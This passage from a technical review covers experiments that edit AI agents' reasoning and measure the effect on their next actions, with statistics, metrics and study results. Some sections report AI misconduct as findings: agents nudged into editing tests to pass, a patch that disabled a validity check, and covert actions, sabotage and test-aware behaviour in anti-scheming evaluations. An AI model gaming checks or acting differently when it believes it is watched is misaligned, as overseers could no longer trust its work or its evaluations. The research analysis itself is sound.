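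If the true difference is 15 points, an experiment with 20 runs per arm has only about a one-in-six chance of finding a statistically significant effect. Raising that chance to four in five takes about 170 runs per arm. A significant result from the smaller experiment would also overstate the effect, because with 20 runs per arm an observed difference has to be around 30 points or more to be significant, about twice the true difference.

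Five runs per arm would give an interval of roughly 60 points on either side. ReplayRCA can use so few because it averages over 62 failed runs, but its results for single runs are very noisy. In one run, the placebo succeeded in three of five continuations at step 42 and in one of five at step 43, a difference that could easily be due to chance. One model proposed a fix at step 42 and scored −60 points because none of its five continuations succeeded. The same result at step 43 would have scored −20.

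Mahale proposes the stricter rule that nobody should report an effect smaller than the noise floor. The rule makes sense for a single pair of runs, but applying it literally to averages would throw away good evidence. In the invented example, 40% of actions change without an edit, yet 200 runs per arm are enough to detect an increase of 15 percentage points.

### Runs from one prefix are not separate tasks

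Suppose all 200 runs per arm start from turn 5 of the date-bug episode. They would give a fairly precise estimate of the edit's effect there, but almost no information about its effect on other bugs, because every run shares the same bug report, files and four earlier turns. The agent might depend on its reasoning in this episode and ignore it in the next.

The table continues the invented example and shows the uncertainty about the average effect across tasks. Here the true effect varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 20 points, and each row uses 200 runs per arm.

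| Tasks | Runs per arm on each task | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | ± 40 points |
| 10 | 20 | ± 16 points |
| 40 | 5 | ± 11 points |
| 200 | 1 | ± 10 points |

An experimenter with a single task would not notice the problem, because the data would not show how much tasks differ and the standard formula would still give ± 10.

Real agents' results vary a lot by task. One agent in the study by Bjarnason and colleagues solved 15.5% of the bugs in all five attempts and 52.9% in at least one, so its attempts had mixed results on about 37% of the bugs and the same result every time on the rest. A study by He and colleagues measured how much the outcomes of repeated continuations varied at different points. The task explained 64% of the differences in this spread, compared with about 20% expected by chance, while the position in the episode and the type of tool explained almost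 none.

In ReplayRCA, too, more failed runs would have helped far more than more continuations. When Canale and Soulis rescored the models with one continuation per arm instead of five, a model's score moved by 3.2 points on average. They estimate that detecting a 10-point difference between two good models would take about 84 failed runs, and a 5-point difference about 337.

The remedy is to calculate the edited-minus-placebo difference for each task and base the interval on how much these differences vary between tasks. Several edits within one episode should likewise count as one task. Running each arm more than once per task is still worthwhile if the experimenter wants to know whether the effect varies between tasks, because with only one pair of runs per task they can't tell a real difference from luck.

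### Sharing the random draws

Another way to reduce noise is to use common random numbers, which means giving the edited and unedited runs the same random draws so that fewer of their differences come from chance. This works well until the two texts diverge, then becomes less and less effective.

One way to sample a token is to give each option a segment of a line from 0 to 1, as long as its probability, and pick the option whose segment contains a random number *u*. Two runs can share *u*. Mahale derives how often they then choose the same option:

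A = Σᵢ max(0, min(Pᵢ, Qᵢ) − max(Pᵢ₋₁, Qᵢ₋₁))

Pᵢ and Qᵢ are the points where the *i*-th segment ends in the two runs. The formula adds up the overlaps between each option's two segments. No method can do better than 1 − TV, where TV is the total variation distance, the amount of probability that has moved from some options to others.

To see how agreement is lost, treat the coding agent's next action as a single draw. Without the edit, it opens the parser with probability 0.6, a log file with 0.2 and the time-zone table with 0.2. With the edit, the probabilities are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. The edit moves 0.2 of the probability from the parser to the time-zone table, so the two runs could agree at most 80% of the time. But the log file's segment also shifts, from 0.6–0.8 to 0.4–0.6, even though its probability is unchanged. No value of *u* selects the log file in both runs, so they agree only 60%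 of the time.

A technique called maximal coupling achieves the full 80%. It keeps the original choice unless the edit made that choice less likely. If the original run opened the parser, the edited run also opens it with probability 0.4/0.6 and otherwise switches to the time-zone table. The software needs both sets of probabilities at every draw, which requires an extra model computation per token.

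Gumbel-max sampling falls in between. It adds separate random noise to the logarithm of each option's probability and picks the option with the highest total. Because the noise is tied to the option rather than to a position on a line, changing one option's probability doesn't shift the other options.

| How the two runs draw | Same action in this example |
|---|---|
| Independently | 36% |
| Shared position on a line | 60% |
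| Shared Gumbel noise | about 77% |
| Maximal coupling | 80% |

The line method works much less well with large vocabularies. With TV held at 0.18, Mahale found that its agreement fell from 63% with 32 options to 0.4% with 100,000, while maximal coupling stayed at 82%. These distributions were artificial and the test hasn't been run on a language model, so only the figure for maximal coupling carries over to language models. Even at 82% agreement per token, two runs would usually diverge within a few tokens, and they would match for 20 in a row only about 2% of the time. At 99%, they would match for 100 in a row about 37% of the time.

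Experimenters must also decide which random draws the two runs should share once their texts differ. If the edited reasoning is one word longer, a simple random-number generator will be out of step from there on. Mahale therefore ties each draw to a fixed label for its place in the run. This keeps turn 6 of one run matched with turn 6 of the other, but the two turns still aren't comparable if the agent is reading a different file in each.

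*Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone, 2026) extends the idea to the environment. The model Llama 3 8B turns a request into settings for a simulated 5G base station, receives measurements of the network's performance and writes a report. The researchers then change the request and estimate what would have happened under the same conditions.

The model's randomness is easy to reproduce because they recorded the Gumbel noise for every token and can reuse it. The environment's noise, such as the state of the radio channel, is hidden, so they trained a neural network on simulator runs to infer which hidden conditions were likely given the settings and measurements. They then sample one of these conditions and run the simulator with it and the new settings.

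On 100 test cases, the method's average error in predicting network throughput was 0.15, compared with 0.28 for a fresh run in the "real" environment and 0.33 for a fresh run in the simulator. The method used a simulator but still had a lower error than the fresh run in the real environment because that run had different random conditions. However, the "real" environment was itself a more detailed simulation, so the method had a much better model of the world than someone experimenting on a coding agent could expect to have. The edit also changed the user's request, not the model's reasoning, and the episode contained only one round of action. Unlike free-form reasoning, a structured list of settings keeps its tokens in the same places from run to run.

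(The name "common random numbers" doesn't always cover the model's own draws. He and colleagues use it for continuations that share a prefix and a fixed environment, with fresh sampling by the model.)

Independent placebo runs are safer for most experiments. Shared draws are worth the extra work mainly for open-weight models and for effects on the next few tokens or the next action.

### When the environment can't be reset

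All of this assumes that the experimenter can return to turn 5 as often as needed. When an agent is serving live customers, the experimenter sees only one continuation. Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026) avoid replay in *Knowing When to Intervene* by assigning interventions at random while the episode runs.

The experimenter first defines which decisions are eligible, for instance every proposed change to a database. Whenever the agent reaches one, the software records the history so far and chooses at random, with equal odds, whether to edit the agent's reasoning. The agent then continues either way. Each decision gets only one treatment, but because the choice doesn't depend on how hard the task is or how well the agent is doing, the two groups of decisions are comparable over many episodes.

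With a fair coin, the simplest estimate is the average final outcome after heads minus the average after tails. Sawarni and colleagues make this estimate more precise by predicting each outcome from the history. Because they know the coin's probability exactly, poor predictions widen the interval but don't bias the estimate.

The result depends on what happens at later decisions. If the coin flips continue, the estimate is the effect of one intervention in episodes that contain other random interventions. The same data can give the effect of a single intervention with none afterwards, but this requires a statistical model of how effects vary with the history, and the model could be wrong. Estimating the effect of a policy, such as always reviewing order cancellations, requires a similar model. The researchers compared their estimates for nine such policies with direct trials of 456 episodes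 each, and the intervals overlapped in every case.

One experiment used coding problems, some of which had contradictory tests. After each of the agent's first five failed submissions, a coin flip determined whether it received a neutral note or a message encouraging it to break the rules by editing the tests. The message raised the rate of rule-breaking by an estimated 3.3 percentage points after the first failure (95% interval 0.6 to 6.1) and 9.4 points after the fifth (2.9 to 15.9). The intervals overlap, so it isn't clear that the agent became more susceptible after more failures.

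The other experiments had a second model review proposed tool calls. None edited reasoning, but the same design would work for reasoning edits. At each eligible turn, the software would pause the agent before its tool call and randomly choose whether to replace a sentence or put the original back. It would have to pause and restart the model in both cases, so that the restart couldn't explain any difference between them.

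The design estimates average effects, so it can't show whether the parser sentence mattered in one particular episode. An episode with ten coin flips still counts as one independent unit, and Sawarni and colleagues calculate their intervals accordingly. Intervals are wide for rare kinds of decision, and a search through dozens of kinds will turn up some apparent effects by chance. Encouraging an agent to blame the wrong file is harmless in a test copy but could harm a customer's account in a live service, where the agent's actions have real consequences.

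### The cost of finding the step that mattered

Replaying episodes might let an experimenter test every step and find the decisive one. He et al. tried this with an agent that had to identify which files in a code repository needed changing. They chose five points in each of 38 episodes, 190 in all, and planned eight continuations per point. Where the agent's next action varied, they compared the outcomes of continuations from successive points. Where it never varied, they substituted another action and actually ran it. The outcome was the share of the correct files that the agent named.

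The experiment used 1,901 continuations and took 12.7 hours. Of the 190 estimated effects, 5.3% were significant at the 5% level, about what chance would produce. None remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

He and colleagues conclude that uncertainty about the outcome belongs mainly to the task and not to individual steps, and that more replays alone would be unlikely to solve the problem. Their finding about spread supports the first conclusion, but the null result is weaker evidence than it looks. With a pass-or-fail outcome and eight runs per arm, a standard exact test can't reach significance unless the arms differ by at least five successes. If only one step in 190 mattered, its effect would stay significant after correction for multiple comparisons only if it turned eight successes into none. Their graded outcome allows somewhat finer distinctions, but at about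 half the points all the continuations had the same score. The study could easily have missed steps with moderate effects.

The task was also easy for this agent, which found all the necessary files in 94% of episodes. A step can't raise a success rate that high by much, and an agent this capable can probably recover from most single bad steps.

Testing all 190 points with 170 runs per arm, the number needed in the invented example, would take about 430 hours, or 18 days, at the same speed. Experiments that edit reasoning would be slow for the same reason if the experimenter tried every sentence and waited for the final outcome each time.

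A narrower experiment takes much less compute. The experimenter can choose one kind of sentence in advance, such as a statement of where the fault lies, and edit one example of it in each of many episodes. If the outcome is the next tool call, each run needs only one response from the model and no working tools. With one edited run and one placebo run per episode, 200 episodes would take 400 responses, fewer than the full continuations that He and colleagues used on ten of their 38 episodes.

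## Comparing the actions that follow

To measure how often an edit changes the next tool call, an experimenter first has to decide when two calls count as the same. For example, the coding agent might open the parser with a file-reading tool in one run and print the same file with a shell command in another. The tool names and arguments differ, but the agent reads the parser in both runs. For longer continuations, the experimenter also has to decide how to score two runs that contain the same actions at different steps.

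### Turning tool calls into comparable actions

TraceProbe, a system that Shu, Chong and colleagues (2026) describe in *What Resolve Rate Hides*, converts the records of different coding agents into one format that gives each step a type, a target and an effect. The nine types are reading a file, writing a file, searching, running a command, planning, navigating, fetching, starting a sub-agent and reasoning. The target is the file path, search query or command. File paths are relative to the top of the code repository, so a file counts as the same file across runs even if each run has its own copy. The effect is the action's outcome, such as whether it failed.

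Two actions match only if all three labels are compatible. A failed attempt to open the parser therefore doesn't match a successful one.

Some effect labels need care in an editing experiment because they depend on what happens later. TraceProbe labels a write "survived" if it lasts to the end of the run and "reverted" if a later write to the same file overwrites it. Two agents could make the same change at turn 6 and get different labels because of what they did at turn 9. Other labels depend on the benchmark's correct patch. If that patch changes only the parser, reading the time-zone table counts as "off-anchor", even if it was sensible at the time. When comparing next actions, it is safer to use only effects that are visible immediately.

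Labelling actions by tool name alone would often be misleading. In 15% of runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software bugs, agents read or searched files through the shell even though they had dedicated tools for that.

The level of detail at which actions are compared can also reverse a conclusion. Shu and colleagues compared failed and successful runs on the same bugs, using pairs of agents that shared a model but used different software around it. In the GPT-5.4 pair, 95% of failed runs searched, read or wrote different files from the successful run, compared with 38.5% in the Claude Opus 4.6 pair. When they compared functions within files, the Opus pair differed more, at 52.4% compared with 42.6% for the GPT-5.4 pair. Agents may look through different files and still reach the same function. The function comparison also covers only cases where TraceProbe could identify the functions,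 so the change of sample may explain part of the reversal.

Exact matching works poorly for actions that are mostly text, such as messages to a customer. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) instead uses a language model trained to judge whether one sentence implies another. It treats two actions as equivalent if each implies the other, opposed if they contradict each other, and partly alike otherwise. This seems reasonable for messages but riskier for tool calls, where deleting record 14 and deleting record 41 are worded almost identically.

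### Seven measures

*Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2026) defines versions of several of the measures below and uses them to predict whether an agent has succeeded.

| Measure | How to calculate it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Same next action | Check whether the first actions after the edit match | Everything after that action |
| First divergence | Find the first position where the runs differ | Whether the runs come back together |
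| Position-by-position agreement | Count the positions where the actions match, up to the end of the shorter run | Identical stretches that start a step earlier or later |
| Edit distance | Find the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sequence into the other | How much each change matters |
| Overlap of action sets | Divide the number of distinct actions in both runs by the number in either | Order and repetition |
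| Distance between action distributions | Compare the share of each run that each action takes up | Order and total length |
| Final state | Compare the files and records at the end | Whatever the agent read, or changed and then restored |

Researchers usually divide the edit distance by the length of the longer run, so that 0 means identical and 1 means entirely different. For distributions, Bouchard and Chauhan use the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

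JSD(p, q) = ½ D_KL(p ‖ m) + ½ D_KL(q ‖ m)

Here p and q are the action shares in the two runs, m is their average, and D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. With base-2 logarithms, the result is between 0 and 1.

Suppose the original coding agent reads the parser, edits it, runs the tests and submits. In one edited run, the detour, the agent reads the time-zone table first and then does exactly what the original did. In a second, the wrong repair, the agent reads the time-zone table, edits it, runs the tests and submits. The report's table compares each edited run with the original, labeling each action first by tool and target, then by tool alone.

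| Measure | Detour: tool and target | Detour: tool only | Wrong repair: tool and target | Wrong repair: tool only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same next action | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| First divergence | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 1 | None |
| Position-by-position agreement | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Edit distance (divided by longer length) | 1 (0.2) | 1 (0.2) | 2 (0.5) | 0 (0) |
| Overlap of action sets | 0.80 | 1 | 0.33 | 1 |
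| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Final state | Same | Same | Different | Different |

When the comparison includes each action's target, position-by-position agreement incorrectly ranks the wrong repair above the detour. The detour contains every original action, but an extra step at the start shifts them all, so no positions match. The wrong repair doesn't change the parser, yet it matches at two positions. Edit distance handles the shift correctly because it counts the extra step as a single insertion. When the comparison uses only tool names, every action measure scores the wrong repair as a perfect match, even though the agent rewrote the wrong file.

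Edit distance also has a weakness, because it counts all insertions equally. If the detour had begun by deleting the time-zone table instead of reading it, the distance would still be 1.

Sociologists face the same choice when they compare careers. Studer and Ritschard (2014), in *A comparative review of sequence dissimilarity measures*, conclude that no measure is best for every purpose, because sequences can differ in order, timing and duration. Two people may both spend one year in education, four unemployed and one in full-time work, but one finds work in the fourth year and the other in the sixth. Comparing only the totals would make their careers look identical. With agents, exact timing seldom matters for its own sake, but order often does, as when an agent runs the tests before submitting a patch rather than afterwards.

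Whether the next action is a useful measure depends on the task. In the customer-service tasks that Bouchard and Chauhan studied, agreement on the first action predicted success barely better than chance, because the first action was almost always a message to the user. An experimenter editing such an agent's reasoning would learn more from the next tool call that looks something up or changes a record.

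### Comparing final states

Many agent benchmarks already score the final state because different sequences of tool calls can correctly fulfill the same request. *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* (2026) gives this reason for τ-bench, τ²-bench and AppWorld.

*Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) is a benchmark that measures an agent's actions by the changes they make to copies of workplace services such as Slack and Google Calendar. The software saves every database table before and after a run, then lists the records that the agent added, deleted or changed. It ignores fields that vary anyway, such as the time of the last update. The agent fails if it makes any other change that the task didn't call for, including changes to unrelated records.

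An editing experiment can use the same lists without defining a correct result. The experimenter lists the records each run changes and checks whether edited runs change different records from placebo runs. New records may have arbitrary identifiers, so matching them by content is better.

For code, passing the same tests is a weak standard for "the same final state". In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) examined three coding agents' patches that had passed the benchmark's tests. They had a language model write new tests to find differences in behaviour between each patch and the developers' own fix. These tests exposed differences in 29.6% of the patches. One patch to a mathematics library stopped a false error message by switching off the check behind it, so the library also accepted the invalid inputs the check was meant to catch.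 The same technique could compare a patch from an edited run with one from a placebo run.

Another option is to use a language model to judge whether two runs reached the same outcome. Bouchard and Chauhan tested such a judge against database records on 1,365 pairs of runs. Of the pairs it labelled equivalent, 88% were, and it identified 93% of all the equivalent pairs. But the test left out pairs in which both runs failed, because the database check couldn't establish whether those runs were equivalent. The judge is therefore untested on edits that turn one kind of failure into another.

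A final-state comparison also can't detect a change that the agent made and then undid. Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, track the files throughout the run instead. At each step *t*, they calculate the distance from the closest known correct patch:

D(t) = 1 − (changes from that patch already in the files ÷ all changes in that patch)

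The distance starts at 1 and falls to 0 as the agent completes the repair. Backtracking is the current distance minus the lowest distance so far. If the coding agent makes half the correct fix and then removes it, the distance rises from 0.5 to 1 and backtracking is 0.5.

The formula counts only changes that belong in the correct patch. If the agent rewrote the time-zone table and later restored it, D would stay at 1, just as if the agent had spent those turns reading. The experimenter can detect such edits by listing every file that each run changed at any point. Comparing these lists, instead of comparing the files turn by turn, also avoids the problem of shifted steps.

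### How much unedited runs agree

To interpret a distance of 0.2, the experimenter needs to know how far apart unedited runs are. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, measured this for six models on 19 office tasks, such as finding a contact and sending an email. Each model attempted each task ten times at a temperature of 1.0, for 1,140 runs in all. The ten tools were simulated and always gave the same result for the same input, so any differences between runs came from the models.

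Tool-sequence similarity is 1 minus the normalised edit distance between the sequences of tool names in two runs, averaged over all pairs of runs. Argument consistency is the number of arguments that two calls share at each step, divided by the number that appear in either call. Yagubyan also recorded where each pair of runs first differed and whether their final messages matched exactly.

| Measure | Average for unedited runs |
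|---|---|
| Tool-sequence similarity | 0.87 |
| Argument consistency | 0.69 |
| First differences that fell in steps 1 or 2 | 60% |
| Exact match of the final message | Under 5% |

When only tool names are compared, the coding agent's detour has a similarity of 0.8 to the original run. That is below the average of 0.87, but Llama 3.3 70B averaged only 0.71, and deliberately vague requests averaged 0.79. A similarity of 0.8 could therefore result from the edit in one agent and from ordinary variation in another.

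Yagubyan takes the 60% figure as evidence that agents diverge early, and suggests monitoring only the first two tool calls. However, even the hard tasks took an average of only three calls, so most runs had few later steps at which to differ. The figure tells us little about an agent that works for 50 turns. (Unedited runs also diverged early in the longer episodes that Bjarnason and colleagues studied, so an early divergence isn't by itself evidence that an edit had an effect.)

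Argument consistency has the same problem with shifted steps as position-by-position agreement. It compares the third call in one run with the third call in the other, so one extra call near the start lowers the score for every later step. This may explain part of the gap between 0.87 and 0.69.

Variation in tool names was also associated with failure. Where tool-sequence similarity was at least 0.90, 90.2% of runs were correct, compared with 61.2% below that level. Argument consistency had no significant relationship with correctness, and Yagubyan calls argument variation "benign". That may be fair for the wording of a search query, but arguments also include the recipient of an email and the name of a file to delete. An experimenter interested in safety should keep arguments like these in the action label and leave out only those that don't matter.

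### A web agent with one option removed

Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, compared action sequences after a small intervention. Their agent, based on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, worked on live websites. At each step it received a list of available actions, wrote a one-sentence thought and chose an action. The researchers then removed that action from the list and ran the agent again.

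The experiment edited the agent's menu of actions rather than its reasoning, so the agent had to choose a different action, whereas an agent with an edited thought can still take its original one. In this experiment the agent could also write a new thought, so the results can't show whether its reasoning influenced what it did.

| Steps after the removal | Same action in both runs | Overlap between the words on the two pages |
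|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.1% | 0.52 |
| 2 | 22.2% | 0.63 |
| 3 | 27.3% | 0.67 |

Aghzal and colleagues conclude that the runs were in "entirely different parts of the website" within one step, but their results don't establish that much. The metric compares actions position by position, so an agent that took one extra click and then followed its original route could score zero. The overlap between pages also rose over the next two steps, which could mean some runs were converging again.

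The larger problem is that the researchers report no placebo runs, so we don't know how often the agent repeated its actions when the menu stayed the same. Because the pages were live, even two visits to the same page might have an overlap below 1. If unedited reruns agreed on 90% of actions, the removal had a large effect, but if they agreed on 35%, it had a small one.

### Which measures to report

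For the coding agent, a good set would have three parts:

- **The next action**, labelled by tool and target. If the edit names the time-zone table, the main result is how often the agent opens that file next.
- **The normalised edit distance** over the rest of the run, calculated once with targets and once with tool names alone. A large gap between the two suggests that the agent followed a similar procedure on different files.
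- **The changes to files and records**, including any that the agent later undid, together with the final state.

First divergence and position-by-position agreement are easy to misread on their own. For a specific question, other measures are worth adding, such as how often an agent rereads the same file after losing its earlier reasoning.

Each result needs its placebo value beside it. For a rate, the effect is simply the difference between the two.

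Distances are more complicated because they describe pairs of runs. Subtracting the average distance between placebo runs from the average distance between edited and placebo runs can miss an effect of the edit. Suppose placebo runs open the parser half the time and a log file half the time, while edited runs always open the parser. Two placebo runs differ half the time, and so do an edited run and a placebo run. The subtraction therefore gives zero, even though the edit raised the rate of opening the parser from 50% to 100%.

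Including the distance between edited runs solves this:

2 × d(edited, placebo) − d(placebo, placebo) − d(edited, edited)

Each d is an average over pairs of different runs from the same prefix. In this example the result is 2 × 0.5 − 0.5 − 0 = 0.5. To check whether this could be chance, the experimenter can repeatedly shuffle the "edited" and "placebo" labels among the runs of each task and count how often the shuffled data give a value at least as large.

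## What edits do to the next action

Most experiments that edit current reasoning stop at the next action. Researchers interrupt a model partway through its reasoning, change the text, make the model act at once and record which action it is most likely to take. With an open-weight model, they can read the probability of each action directly instead of estimating it from dozens of runs. This makes the results precise, but the model can't reconsider before it acts.

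### Swapped thoughts in a household simulation

In *ReflAct*, Kim, Rhee and colleagues (2025) ran an early version of this experiment in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. Their agent used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model, and had to heat an apple and put it in the garbage can. After two rounds of thought and action, it had opened the microwave. The researchers then gave it either no thought or one of three prepared thoughts, and recorded the probabilities of its next actions.

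Without a thought, the agent already gave a high probability to heating the apple, although "put" and "go" remained possible. A relevant thought concentrated the probability on suitable actions, while two wrong or conflicting thoughts shifted it towards unsuitable ones. A wrong thought could mislead the agent even when it favoured the right action without one. Kim and colleagues conclude that the model relies mainly on its thought and much less on the rest of the history, but one moment in one task is limited evidence for that conclusion.

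They also ran the agent on 134 tasks, with and without thoughts, and measured how widely it spread its probabilities:

H = −Σ π(a) log π(a)

Here π(a) is the probability of action *a*, and H is the entropy, which is 0 when one action is certain. The average entropy was 1.23 without thoughts and 0.30 with them. If the logarithms are natural, that is like choosing evenly among 3.4 actions without thoughts and 1.35 with them.

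Thinking seems to make the agent more decisive, though some of the uncertainty may now lie in which thought it writes. Suppose the coding agent blames the parser in half its runs and the time-zone table in the other half, and always opens the file it blames. Its action is certain once the thought is written, but still varies between runs as much as before.

Success rates better show how much the thoughts helped. GPT-4o completed 76.1% of the ALFWorld tasks without thoughts and 85.1% with them, so most tasks didn't need them. On some tasks, the agent succeeded without thoughts but failed with them. When the prompt asked the agent to reflect on its state and goal instead of planning its next action, the rate rose to 93.3%. The new prompt also changed the instructions and the worked example, so the different thoughts may not explain the whole increase.

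### Transplanted and inserted reasoning

*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports larger tests with better controls. The tests used gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, in a nine-by-nine grid where the agent must fetch a key and unlock a door to reach its goal. At each turn the model reads the whole grid, reasons, and moves left, right, up or down. It doesn't see its earlier turns, so retained reasoning can't complicate the results.

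In one experiment, the researchers gave the model the grid from one decision, A, with about the first 10%, 50% or 90% of the reasoning from another decision, B, that had ended in a different move. They then forced the model to choose a move. It mostly followed the reasoning rather than the grid. Across 396 such pairs, B's move had a probability of 60% to 67%, depending on how much of the reasoning was kept, and A's had 13% to 17%.

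It isn't clear why the shortest excerpts had such a strong effect. In ordinary runs, the model's eventual move had an average probability of only 35% over the first tenth of the reasoning. In this task, the model often reconstructs the grid early in its reasoning, so B's transplanted text may have given it a wrong position as well as a different plan.

A second experiment changed much less. At 240 points, Okcu and colleagues added a sentence saying that the model's current second choice was the correct move, then forced the model to move. The table covers the 201 cases where the suggested move differed from the one the model eventually made in the original run.

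| Probability of the eventual move before the insertion | Cases that switched to the suggested move |
|---|---|
| Below 70% | 100% |
| 70% to 85% | 92.5% |
| 85% to 95% | 90.0% |
| 95% or more | 62.5% |

Adding a neutral sentence changed the preferred move at only 9.6% of the points, so the switches weren't just a reaction to extra text. Adding a sentence that supported the model's first choice raised that choice's average probability from 76% to 99%.

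These effects are large, but the inserted sentence explicitly stated what the model should do, and the model had to move immediately after reading it. In an ordinary episode, the model could have then written "but there is a wall there" and returned to its first choice.

### Steering the model without changing the text

The same researchers tried to change the move by editing the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes each token. They worked on the last 12 tokens of reasoning, where the activations were a good indicator of how settled the choice was. One method, steering, adds a fixed pattern of numbers, called a direction, to the activations. Steering with a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as a random direction of equal size. Replacing the activations for all 12 tokens with those from another decision produced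 that decision's move in only 20.8% of cases at the best layer.

Text can affect the move only through activations, so this doesn't mean that the text controls the model while its internal computation doesn't. The two interventions were also very unequal. An inserted sentence adds new content that the model can use at every layer, whereas the steering altered a short stretch and left the activations for all the earlier reasoning unchanged. The researchers had chosen that stretch because it indicated how settled the choice was, which is different from indicating what the choice was. They accept that the information there may still affect the decision.

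### When the preference settles

To find out when gpt-oss-20b settles on a move, Okcu and colleagues interrupted its reasoning at 98,310 points across 1,276 decisions and forced a move at each point. They define commitment as the earliest point after which the preferred move never changes. The median commitment point was 49% of the way through the reasoning. The preferred move changed six times on average before commitment.

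The model's preference usually settled well before the model stated its choice. The researchers identified a sentence that committed to a move in 753 decisions, and in all but one the preference had settled before that sentence, by a median of 523 tokens. The coding agent's sentence "I'll open the parser" could likewise come too late to be worth editing.

Despite this early commitment, the first half of the reasoning could well have shaped the decision that the second half explained. The average probability of the eventual move rose from 35% in the first tenth of the reasoning to 92% in the final quarter. The rise was almost the same when the researchers counted only points before the text had mentioned any move as a choice, so the model wasn't just repeating a move it had already named.

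Commitment also describes only undisturbed runs, not how easily an edit can change the choice. Even when the eventual move had a probability of at least 95%, the inserted suggestion changed it in most cases.

The study's title refers to a separate measure of whether the model's moves fit what it appears to believe:

gap = max over a′ of E[g(T(s, a′))] − E[g(T(s, a))]

Here *s* is a possible state of the grid, *a* is the move the model made, and T gives the state that a move leads to. The function *g*, which the researchers inferred from the model's moves, is the value the model seems to place on that state. E averages over the states the model might believe it is in, estimated from its activations. The gap is zero when no other move looks better by these estimates.

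The average gap fell from 0.467, when the model had to move without reasoning, to 0.268 after reasoning. But the best guess of the model's position from its activations was right 34.8% of the time before reasoning and only 13.1% after. Okcu and colleagues infer that reasoning improves the fit between beliefs and actions without giving the model a clearer picture of the grid. That is plausible, but the inferred values were poor. Before reasoning, they correctly predicted only 29.2% of unseen moves, compared with 25% for random guessing among four moves.

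### Remarks about being tested

Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), a joint project with OpenAI, covers 26 evaluations of covert actions, such as lying, sabotaging useful work or deliberately doing badly on a test. The models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they might be in an evaluation, and sometimes behaved better because of it. The researchers removed such remarks, or inserted ones like "This might be an alignment test", and measured how often the model then acted covertly. In OpenAI's o3, reasoning about being evaluated made covert actions less common.

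This result is more informative than one from insertion alone because remarks were both inserted and removed. Insertion can't show whether the model's own remarks affected what it did next. Removing them may still underestimate the effect of the suspicion behind them, because whatever made the scenario look like a test remains in the prefix.

The study's best-known figures come from training rather than from these edits. Training o3 to apply written rules against deception reduced its covert actions from 13% to 0.4%. It also raised the share of samples in which o3 mentioned being evaluated, from 2.3% to 4.5%. The edits show that some of the apparent improvement could come from the model recognising the tests.

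By a rough calculation, the written remarks can explain at most a little over a third of the 12.6-point fall in covert actions. They appeared in 4.5% of samples, so if the percentages describe the same mix of samples, they can't have prevented covert actions in more than 4.5% of samples. For the smaller o4-mini, the remarks rose to 5.5% of samples and covert actions fell by 8.4 points, so the remarks could explain up to about two thirds of that fall. Neither limit covers suspicions that the models never wrote down.

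### Choices that precede the text

If a model has chosen its action before it starts to write, an edit to its reasoning may overturn the choice without revealing how the model made it. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) looked for such early choices in two small open models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. For each request in two sets, the models had to decide whether to call a tool. The researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict the decision from activations just before the first word of reasoning.

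The probe's score is its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random case with a tool call above a random case without one. A useless probe scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. The score was above 0.90 for both models on both sets, and above 0.95 in three of the four combinations. The choice the probe detected at the start of the reasoning matched the one it detected at the end more than 80% of the time.

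Even if the probe predicts well, the model may not have decided yet. The request and the list of tools often make the right choice fairly obvious, and the probe may be detecting that. Comparing the probe with a classifier that reads only the prompt would help separate the two explanations, but the main results don't include that comparison.

Steering provides more direct evidence. Esakkiraja and colleagues calculated the average difference between a model's activations when it called a tool and when it didn't, then added this difference to the activations or subtracted it. At the strongest settings, this reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the requests and the direction of the change. Steering with a vector from an unrelated true-or-false task reversed no decisions.

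In one example, a user asks Qwen3-4B to play the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool changes the volume. Without steering, the model explains that it can't play music. When steered towards a tool call, it reasons that the tool must be what the user wants and sets the volume to 100. Two other models classified how the reasoning changed when steering reversed Qwen's decision. On one set of requests, they agreed on 58 of the reversals towards a tool call, and in 53 of these the reasoning contained invented facts or intentions that supported the call.

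The reasoning in these cases looks like justification after the fact, but the reversals don't show that the model had made its choice before it began writing, because the steering continued while it wrote its reasoning and chose its action. At full strength, the steering also reversed more of Qwen3-4B's decisions when the model reasoned (26% to 62%) than when it didn't (18% to 29%). If the reasoning only justified a decision already made, it should have made little difference. It seems more likely that the steering changed the reasoning, which then helped change the action.

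### Truncation and neutral filler

Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, include the missing comparison with the prompt. Their agent, based on Qwen3-8B, reads a group conversation and decides whether to speak or stay silent. Before it reasoned, a probe scored 0.66, while a classifier that saw only the text scored 0.63. The probe's score stayed near that level for three quarters of the reasoning and reached 0.98 at the end. (Full conversations, as opposed to the short reconstructed ones in this test, did give a modest early signal.)

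The three studies therefore place the decision at quite different points.

| Decision | Evidence at the start | When the choice becomes stable or readable |
|---|---|---|
| Which way to move (Okcu and colleagues) | The eventual move averages 35% over the first tenth | Around halfway, at the median |
| Whether to call a tool (Esakkiraja and colleagues) | The probe scores above 0.90 | Often before the reasoning, with a dip early on |
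| Whether to speak (Mendi and Bent) | The probe scores 0.66 | In the last quarter |

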